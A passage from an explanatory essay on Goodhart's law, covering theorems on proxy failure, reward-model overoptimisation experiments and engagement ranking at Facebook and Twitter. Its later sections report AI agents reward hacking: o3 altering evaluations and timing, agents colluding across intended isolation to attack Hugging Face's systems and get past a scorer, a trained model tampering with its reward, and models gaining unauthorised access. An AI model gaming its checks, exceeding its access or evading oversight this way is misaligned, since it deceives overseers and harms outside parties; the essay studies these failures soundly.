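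In the bounded case with power-law errors, the expected value of the goal falls back to its average without selection, but not below it. A school that hired on such a proxy would eventually do no better than if it hired at random. Selection can do worse than chance only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. As selection gets stricter, the expected value of the goal falls without bound.

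El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose behaviour depended on a single number. Users gave feedback on what they saw, but past recommendations shifted their preferences, and the test used to choose the recommender underestimated this shift. Across 100,000 versions, the test score and users' real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the best test score gave users a satisfaction score of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the version that satisfied them most. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real systems, but the simulation shows that a very simple program can have the problem. They write that strong Goodhart may apply to essentially any algorithm that changes a complex environment, even one that uses no machine learning.

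### Benign, weak and strong outcomes

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. They also define the possible outcomes by what happens to the goal as well as to the correlation:

- With *no* Goodhart effect, the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum.
- In a *benign* outcome, the correlation fades to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum.
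- In a *weak* outcome, the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- In a *strong* outcome, the expected goal approaches its minimum.

"Strong" therefore means something more severe here than in the 2024 paper. A bounded goal with independent power-law errors counts as strong under the 2024 definition, because the correlation turns negative, but only as weak under the later one, because the goal falls back to its average rather than to its minimum.

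With bell curves, Majka and El-Mhamdi find a benign outcome even if the goal and the error are related, as long as the goal varies more than the error does. When people accept only scores above a high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly

(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. If a is 4, b is 1 and c is 0, the expected goal is 80% of the threshold. If c rises to 1, it is 71%, because the error now accounts for more of each high score.

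Selection does much more harm in the heavy-tailed example, where the candidates with the lowest goal values tend to have the largest errors. This might happen if the worst clinics had the most reason to falsify their figures. The clinics at the top of the ranking would then be mostly bad ones. The average goal value without selection is 1. With a threshold of 10 and a smallest possible error of 1, selection lowers it to about 0.01 if the density of large errors falls with the cube of their size, and to about 0.001 if it falls with the fourth power. The thinner tail gives the worse result here, so tail thickness is not always the most important thing to know.

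Majka and El-Mhamdi also describe a related result from "Catastrophic Goodhart" (Kwa et al., 2024). Developers who train a language model on a proxy often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour. They measure this distance with KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that the two models give to each output. Kwa and co-authors show that when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always a model with an arbitrarily high proxy score, a small penalty and a low true reward.

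For example, suppose the chance that the original model's output scores above x on the proxy is 1/x². A new model behaves as before 99% of the time and produces outputs that score above a million the other 1% of the time. Its average score is at least 10,000, for a penalty of about 0.22. If those outputs score above a billion instead, the average is at least 10 million, but the penalty is only about 0.36. Users gain almost nothing in either case, because 99% of the model's behaviour is unchanged.

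### Whether harm is the default

Maier, Maier and David (2025) use these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI. They argue that, contrary to a common assumption, training does not produce a system that satisfies its stated objective, because models have limited capacity, training data is finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective is itself only a proxy for what developers want. A gap therefore always remains between the developers' intent and the system's behaviour, and nobody can know the shape of the gap's tail.

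Maier and colleagues argue that avoiding the strong outcome requires the gap to have a thinner tail than the goal. They think a thinner tail is unlikely for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow in any of the many directions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, so they call the strong outcome "a plausible default". Because nobody can tell in advance where harm will begin, they recommend stopping training early or restricting the model's capacity.

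The theorems support a weaker claim than this. A uniformly distributed goal has no tail beyond its maximum, so an exponential error has a thicker tail than the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that even in this case the result is only a plateau, so avoiding harm does not require the error to have the thinner tail. Not knowing the error's distribution is also not evidence that the distribution is a harmful one. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the proofs cover only particular families of distributions, and their claim about the default rests on informal reasoning about real gaps between proxy and goal.

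The imperfect training they describe may also prevent harm. If training never fully satisfies the objective, it may never push the proxy to the extremes at which the harmful results apply. They list early stopping as one of the training errors and also recommend it as a safeguard.

A limit could still be sensible even if harm isn't the default, because a 5% chance of an irreversible disaster would justify considerable caution. But if nobody can locate the danger point, developers can't be sure that a given limit is below it. And loss of control follows from the argument only if we add the premise that capable agents will seek power and resist correction, which makes it an argument about general AI.

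### Looking for generality in the theorems

None of these theorems includes a variable for how general the optimiser's intelligence is, so a simple system and a superintelligent one that reached the same state would do the same harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on which attributes the proxy omits, how far they can fall and whether optimisation is complete, and it holds for any optimisation algorithm. Neth's result also depends on how good the starting point is. The tail results depend on how strict the selection is, how large and heavy-tailed the errors are, and how the errors relate to the goal.

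*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) comes closest to including a capability term. Its agent knows its environment completely and chooses whatever maximises a fixed proxy based on outcomes. The paper compares a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless, while the second may rearrange the world in ways nobody could live with. The paper concludes that, under its conditions, catastrophe comes from extraordinary competence, and simple or random behaviour is safe.

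Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's preferences that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

V is the lowest acceptable value, v is slightly more than the expected value of optimising an objective unrelated to what the designer wants, and p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, though a second version partly relaxes this assumption.

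Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is impossibly large in practice, but this depends heavily on v. If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is roughly the text of a short novel. The figure becomes prohibitive only if acceptable outcomes are astronomically rare among those that a misdirected agent might produce. They may be that rare for an agent that can rearrange the world, but not for a program that sets a building's temperature, because even a random objective would leave most rooms merely uncomfortable.

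Breadth therefore matters indirectly, because a system that can act in more areas of life can reduce more of the things its proxy omits, and reduce them further. That breadth may come from the system's own intelligence or from an institution, as it did when the Australian government's debt collectors provided it for Robodebt's formula.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, given any information about the designer's preferences, however little, some combination of proxy and optimisation pressure gives better results than having no AI, provided that the available starting policies are not all equally good. This supports moderate optimisation as a remedy, but the theorem does not show how to find the right level.

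### Whether narrow systems can reach the harmful range

The town's program could be extremely simple, and would not need the ability to plan or any information about what water is for. If it added 0.1 to roads at each step and took the money from water once the budget ran out, it would pass the peak after 80 steps and cut off the water after 90.

A simple program can apply strict selection just as easily. Suppose an agency uses software that only sorts a million benefit claims by apparent overpayment, and then pursues the top 100. If one claim in a thousand contains a typing error that multiplies the person's earnings by ten, the thousand affected claims are more than enough to fill the list. The agency would then be pursuing typing errors instead of fraud.

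Real systems break many of the theorems' assumptions, often in ways that reduce the harm. Few organisations optimise anything completely, and most revise their targets occasionally. Many scores have a maximum, which limits the possible error, so an exam mark out of 100 can't be wrong by 1,000. The things a proxy omits may also help to raise it. A factory that measures only output still needs workers healthy enough to produce it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, neglecting an omitted attribute only frees resources.

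Other departures from these assumptions make the problem worse. A proxy's errors are often related to the goal, as with the clinics that falsify their figures, and scores can change the behaviour they measure.

The mathematics therefore gives no reason to think that harmful over-optimisation requires general intelligence, but it does not establish how severe the harm from narrow systems will be. "Arbitrarily low utility" is a result about a model in which some omitted attribute can fall without limit, whereas a program that ranks videos can lower only what videos affect.

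Permanent loss of control would require optimisation to weaken people's ability to replace the proxy. This could happen if the proxy omits that ability and weakening it frees resources. Complete optimisation would then drive it to its minimum, along with everything else the proxy omits, even if the system had no desire for power. A company that closes its complaints department to meet a cost target has taken a small step in this direction, but its managers, rather than its software, closed the department, and they can reopen it.

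## Whether more capable systems fail worse: the experiments

The theorems on proxy failure mostly leave out the optimiser's capability, so they can't show whether a more capable system does more damage. Experiments can help, but "capability" can mean several things. A news site that wants more clicks could test a million headlines instead of a thousand, which is more optimisation. It could also replace the model that writes the headlines with one a hundred times the size. Or it could give the job to an agent with general planning ability, which might find that changing the click counter is easier than writing good headlines. The results depend a good deal on which of these the researchers changed.

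### Bigger networks in a traffic simulator

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. They used four simulations: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty rewards as proxies for the true goal in each simulation, trained agents on these proxies, and scored them on the true goal. They also enlarged the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation.

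For five of the nine proxies, larger networks did worse on the true goal. In four of those five, performance on that goal dropped abruptly at a certain network size, which Pan and colleagues call a *phase transition*. In one case, where the agent controlled self-driving cars joining a motorway, the goal was short journeys and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged.

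Keeping a car from merging can raise the average speed. If one car merges with 20 others and all 21 then travel at 94 km/h, the average is 94 km/h. If the car stays stopped on the slip road and the other 20 travel at 100 km/h, the average is about 95 km/h, even though the passenger in the stopped car never reaches their destination.

Whether two of the five results count as failures depends on the choice of goal. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they assume the patient wants the lowest expected cost. At their prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the treatment costs more only if it takes over 4,200 extra units to prevent one visit. Many patients would still prefer it. In the epidemic simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions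 earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because restrictions that early might be politically unpopular. The other three failures are clearer, but they all come from the traffic simulator.

Larger networks sometimes did better on the true goal. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded agents for keeping their plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true goal was the game score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived longer and scored more. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive by doing nothing.

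Pan and colleagues also found that more training on a different Riverraid proxy improved the true result at first and then harmed it. Giving the agent finer control of the cars left the proxy roughly constant but made the true result worse. None of these agents could plan outside its own simulation, so extra optimisation or a bigger network can make proxy failure worse without general intelligence.

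The abrupt drops make failures hard to anticipate. The researchers tested several ways of detecting harmful agents by comparing their behaviour with a trusted agent's, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task. *SimHack* (2026) is more encouraging. It describes a tool that uses earlier training runs to predict when a new one is likely to produce *reward hacking*, in which a trained system scores well on its reward or test in a way its designers did not intend. The predictions held up when the model's size or the learning rate changed, although the tool is better at comparing the risks of different training plans than at reproducing a run in detail.

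### How far optimisation helps before it hurts

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, separated the amount of optimisation from the size of the model. Developers often train language models using a *reward model*, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. Because human ratings are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on its choices. Gao and colleagues then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the gold one.

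They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. They measured how far optimisation had moved the model from its original behaviour by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

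Here α reflects how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower the true score later. Both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n and log is the natural logarithm. The table uses illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
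| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing the best of 150 answers gives the highest true score in this example, and choosing from 24 million is no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers and confirmed it with up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, because heavy selection picks answers unlike any the proxy learned from. In their simple model of regressional failure, the true score keeps rising. The theorems on heavy-tailed errors describe other ways it could fall.

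Larger reward models were better proxies and had a lower β. If β fell from 0.25 to 0.125 in the example, the best achievable score would double to 2. Making the language model larger did not make the problem worse. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but the true score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between the proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

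This is good evidence that bigger models don't always exploit their proxies more, but it covers only two model sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in training methods that use no separate reward model, and smaller models relied more on simple features such as answer length. Larger reward models are not always better proxies either. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploited a weakness. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than some with 3 or 8 billion on most types of weakness.

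*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find an explicit law for its effect. Developers therefore can't use the curves to calculate how much more feedback would postpone the decline. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that were.

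### Agents that can change the scoring

By 2025 some models could do this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated on programming tasks. When asked to write a fast program, o3 found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated, returned it, and interfered with the timing. On another task, it altered the evaluation so that every answer received full marks.

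The traffic agents could not have done anything like this because they could only speed up or slow down their cars. They could exploit the fact that average speed is a bad measure of journey time, but they could not change how the simulator calculated average speed. A narrow system may trigger a bug through its ordinary moves, as the Riverraid agents did. An agent that can read and write programs and has access to the scoring software can look for weaknesses in that software and change it.

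Access to the scoring program appeared to make reward hacking much more common. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as often on another set, where o3 could see the whole scoring program. The second set also used different supporting software and may have been harder, so access was not the only possible cause.

o3 often seemed to know that it was cheating. OpenAI's boat-racing program knew nothing about races, so it could not have known that its designers wanted it to finish. After o3 had produced one of its cheating plans, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered yes. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the task was presented as helping scientists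 with research that had real-world consequences. METR considered the cheating fairly harmless at that stage because it was so easy to spot.

Cheating also makes capability itself harder to measure. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated:

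| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. To test properly whether cheating increases with capability, researchers need a measure of capability that cheating does not distort.

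### Newer models do not always cheat more

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts at tasks from five benchmarks. A violation counted as confirmed only if the record showed that the model knowingly used an improper shortcut that affected, or was meant to affect, its score. The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The table gives the share of passed tasks that involved a confirmed violation.

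| Developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The cheating rate in the last column is not the highest, which contradicts a simple law that more capable models cheat more. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but this explains little of the fall. On the 36 tasks that both models passed, the rate still dropped from 67% to 11%. On another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, the rate rose slightly, from 1.5% for Fable 5 to 3.0% for Fable 5.1.

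Luo and colleagues do not credit the improvement to better alignment. Much of the cheating involved finding the official solution in a project's stored history, and some models may have had easier access to it than others. METR also urged caution in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, saying it could become *more* worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Avoiding detection seems less likely when a model looks up a stored solution, which leaves a visible record, than when it cheats in subtler ways.

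Training may matter more than size in determining how often a model cheats. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found no cheating by Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5% of the tasks, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated 13.9% of the time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of this research, compares that 13.9% with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same family without the same reinforcement learning. This suggests that the difference comes from training rather than size, though the comparison covers only one model family and one benchmark. The survey does not infer any general effect of scale from comparisons between models.

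### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents in the test isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack.

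Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and these agents looked for a general way to get the automated scorer to pass them. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be motivated mainly by learning how the scorer worked, and less by stealing answers. Agents joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved the tasks in the intended way, and they were trying to get past that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check.

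METR's account is independent but incomplete. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and there were so many long records to analyse that they had to rely heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

The incident is the clearest case so far of a proxy failure that spread beyond the task because the agents were general. A traffic controller with an impossible speed target would keep stopping cars, but it could not find other controllers, divide up the work or investigate the people who set the target. In 2023 Rose Hadshar knew of no convincing real-world example of power-seeking by AI. The attack on Hugging Face is at least a candidate, since the agents gained access to outside systems because it might help them with another objective. But that objective was to pass a test, which is far from the lasting control over people that Carlsmith worries about.

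### Training a model to care about the score

One explanation for such behaviour is that training rewards it. Monte MacDiarmid and co-authors reported in November 2025 that reward hacking in training can lead to broader misalignment. In a later Anthropic experiment, described in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues, including MacDiarmid, trained a large model in 80 environments where they knew it could cheat. They wanted to see what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

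The model learned to cheat during training and then behaved badly in other settings. In simulations based partly on the Hugging Face incident, it attacked outside systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. The version before this training never made an unauthorised attack. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

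The model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no high reward for misbehaving. Although it would do a great deal of harm to get a high score, the researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research, sought long-term power, or pursued reward beyond its current task.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses the term *reward-seeker* for a model that aims for whatever it believes the grader will score highly, even when its developers want something else. Such a model may do very well on alignment tests, because those tests also have a grader. Once the grader is gone or no longer has influence, nothing keeps the model's behaviour in line with what its developers want. Greater capability could make this worse, since a model that is better at recognising what a grader rewards will be harder to assess.

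Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and recreated part of one of them. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of the simulated runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic also found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning that had helped the models justify their actions. But a rate of 30% is still high for actions this harmful, and Anthropic warns that reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance.

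### When capability helps

More capable systems may fail less often because they understand the task better and have less need for shortcuts. If so, Robin Hanson may be right to doubt that more capable agents serve their employers worse. *SpecBench* (2026) partly supports him. It gives programming agents tests they can see, then checks their work with tests they can't. Strong and weak models both did very well on the visible tests, but the stronger ones failed fewer of the hidden tests, though even the strongest failed some.

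This is consistent with the rising rates that Luo and colleagues found between some generations of models, because the two studies measure different things. A weak programmer who can't build a working payment system may write code that handles only the three sample payments in the visible tests. SpecBench would record a large gap between the visible and hidden results, whether or not the programmer meant to cheat. A strong programmer could build the whole system, but could also find and copy the official solution, which would pass the hidden tests too. Greater capability can therefore reduce failures from incompetence while creating more opportunities for deliberate ones.

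A model can also understand a goal without pursuing it, as o3's answers about its own cheating show. Understanding helps most when training rewards the model for doing what people meant. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that larger models and better-designed rewards each reduced reward hacking in models that work with both images and text. The best combination, which used a 32-billion-parameter model, still had a reward hacking rate of 11.9%.

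Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on Wordle and two other puzzles at five levels of difficulty, with ways to cheat available in each. Most models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. A more capable model finds any given puzzle easier, which should make it cheat less, but people also tend to give more capable models harder work. Suppose a model cheats on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If hard tasks go from 10% to 60% of its work, its overall cheating rate rises from 3.8% to 12.8%, even though its rate on each kind of task stays the same.

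## Engagement ranking on social media as a large-scale test

Most large social media platforms use software to rank posts for each user, largely by predicted *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, commenting, sharing or watching to the end. Companies treat these predictions as a proxy for what users want to see. The prediction models are narrow, since they only estimate how somebody will respond to a post, but they influence what billions of people read and watch.

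Proponents of all four views can draw on this case. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen begin one of their pathways to catastrophe with engagement ranking, while Ngo and Christiano disagreed about whether Facebook's news feed meaningfully steers society. Optimists can point out that companies have repeatedly changed what they rank by. The case is also unusually easy to test, because researchers can give randomly chosen users a different feed and see what changes, whereas applying Robodebt to a random half of benefit recipients would have been unethical.

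### How a ranking score is put together

A platform's models first estimate how likely a user is to take each of several actions on a post. The platform then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes Twitter's algorithm in April 2023, which predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes.

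People at the company choose the weights, and their choice can change the order of the feed. The table below uses three weights that Facebook adopted in early 2018, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. Facebook gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji, and 30 for a "significant" comment, roughly one with at least five different words. The probabilities in the table are invented.

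| | Holiday photo | Political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a reaction emoji | 4% | 6% |
| Chance of a significant comment | 1% | 3% |
| Score if a comment is worth 30 | 0.90 | 1.30 |
| Score if a comment is worth 5 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

The political post ranks first under Facebook's weights because it is three times as likely to attract a comment. If the weight on comments falls to 5, the photo ranks first, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Facebook also multiplied the points by a figure for how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. If only strangers were likely to respond to the political post, its score under Facebook's weights would fall from 1.30 to 0.39.

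Friendly and hostile comments count equally in this sum, so a post under which thirty people quarrel earns as many points from those comments as one under which thirty people congratulate a couple on their wedding.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour contact with friends and family over passive viewing, which research had linked to poorer well-being. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, used internal documents to describe a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017, and the company feared people might eventually stop using Facebook.

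Facebook called the new measure *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI, and built the first version in little more than a month. Metz reports that the company surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which responses they found meaningful. The people surveyed cared more about who responded than about the type of response, and many placed little value on having their posts reshared. Facebook still gave a reshare with no added text five times as many points as a like.

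The change did some of what Facebook wanted. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from people close to them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But many of the users Facebook surveyed that summer felt their feeds had got worse.

Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, soon complained to Facebook that under the new formula his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In November 2018 a Facebook employee found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they attracted more negative comments, and then found the same problem at other popular publishers.

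Political parties also changed what they posted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the ranking change. Spanish parties said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement.

These are the parties' own accounts, and a party that runs a nasty campaign has reason to blame an algorithm. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but the count covers the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence, which could explain much of the rise. The complaints are more credible because Facebook's researchers heard similar ones in Taiwan and India, and because the company's data scientists concluded that weighting reshares heavily amplified angry voices.

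MSI is therefore a better example of Goodhart's law in the strict sense than Robodebt. Facebook introduced it partly to correct an earlier proxy, time spent on the platform, and made some effort to find out what users valued. Much of the damage came afterwards, as publishers and political parties changed what they posted. This is a form of performative prediction, since the ranking altered the material it ranked.

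Facebook's staff proposed several repairs, including no longer boosting posts that the software predicted long chains of people would reshare. Early tests on posts about health and civic matters reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing it more widely but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". The company was therefore judging a repair to its proxy partly by how the repair affected that proxy. Facebook did cut the weight of the "angry" emoji, first to 1.5 points and then, in autumn 2020, to zero.

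A Facebook spokesman replied to the reporting that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is a fair objection to blaming the formula for polarisation as a whole, but it doesn't address the narrower complaint that the formula rewarded people for making arguments worse.

### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

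In August 2017 Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of killing, rape and arson that drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission published its report a year later. According to *'The Role of Social Media is Significant'* (Irving, 2018), the mission found that social media played a significant role in spreading hate speech, which helped create a climate in which the catastrophe was predictable. The mission also cited a Facebook post by the army's commander-in-chief as evidence of planning and genocidal intent. It called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective" (Euronews, 2018). In March 2018 the mission's chairman had gone further and spoken of social media's "determining role" in the conflict, according to Time.

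In *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024), a second UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, analysed material from July to December 2017 on 43 Facebook pages. According to The Star's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024), the Mechanism found clear evidence that the army was secretly behind dozens of seemingly unrelated pages that spread hatred of the Rohingya.

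These findings concern who spread hatred on Facebook and how poorly the company policed it. Amnesty International (2022) reports that Facebook had one Burmese-speaking moderator for Myanmar in mid-2014 and, by one investigation's count, only five Burmese speakers to monitor 18 million users in April 2018. The UN mission reported one post four times because it targeted a human rights defender and people were calling for his death under it. Each time, Facebook replied that the post broke no rule. According to The Diplomat's *Meta Should Pay Reparations to Rohingya Refugees, Rights Group Says* (2022), Facebook admitted in late 2018 that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. A platform that showed the newest posts first, instead of ranking them by engagement, could have failed in all these ways.

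The claim that *ranking* made the violence worse comes mainly from Amnesty International, which argues that Facebook's algorithms amplified hatred of the Rohingya and fuelled the attacks. The UN mission did not examine the algorithms, and one of its members, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty that the mission had no information at the time about how they worked. The mission also regretted that Facebook would not provide data on how hate speech spread in Myanmar.

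Amnesty International's evidence makes its claim plausible but does not establish how much difference ranking made. In 2014, Facebook supported a Myanmar activist campaign by releasing stickers with messages such as "Think before you share", which people could put on hateful posts. The activists found that Facebook's software counted each sticker as engagement, which made the posts more popular. An aid worker recalled that in 2017 the comments with the most reactions appeared first, and that these were often the vilest.

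The most precise figure comes from Facebook's staff, who found that over 70% of the views of a video by Wirathu, a monk who led much of the agitation against the Rohingya, came from automatic recommendations. If none of those viewers would have found the video otherwise, recommendations more than tripled its views. But the finding dates from 2020, three years after the massacres, and Facebook's software may have worked differently in 2017. The MSI formula can't have contributed to the 2017 violence, because Facebook launched it in January 2018.

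Rohingya refugees sued Facebook for $150 billion in late 2021. Two American rulings in other cases concern platforms' legal responsibility for their recommendation algorithms, but neither establishes what effects ranking has. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an Islamic State attack in Istanbul, partly because their algorithms matched any kind of content with the users likely to view it. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court revived part of a case over a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended videos of a choking challenge. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech, so the law that shields platforms from liability for their users' posts did not cover them.

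### What users say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they would choose for themselves. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all these tweets in random order.

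The researchers express differences in standard deviations (SD). If anger scores followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD would mean that the average tweet in the ranked feed was angrier than 68% of those in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
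| Hostility towards political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed kept people on the platform longer. For political tweets, ranking therefore raised engagement, the proxy, but worked against the goal by choosing tweets that people were less likely to want. For tweets in general, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's overall user base, so the exact figures may not apply to all users.

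Facebook's staff saw a similar tension. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes a 2018 presentation in which an employee wrote that usage dropped immediately wherever the company turned ranking off. The employee also argued that ranking discouraged personal posts, because people could add friends they hardly cared about and rely on the software to hide most of what those friends shared. Some colleagues disagreed.

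### Switching the ranking off, and on

The Twitter audit measured how people reacted to single tweets. Other researchers have changed people's feeds for weeks and then asked about their politics. During the 2020 US election, Andrew Guess and co-authors worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to give consenting users of both platforms a chronological feed. Their paper, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), reports that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, although Facebook users saw less uncivil content. The researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes or on *affective polarisation*, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

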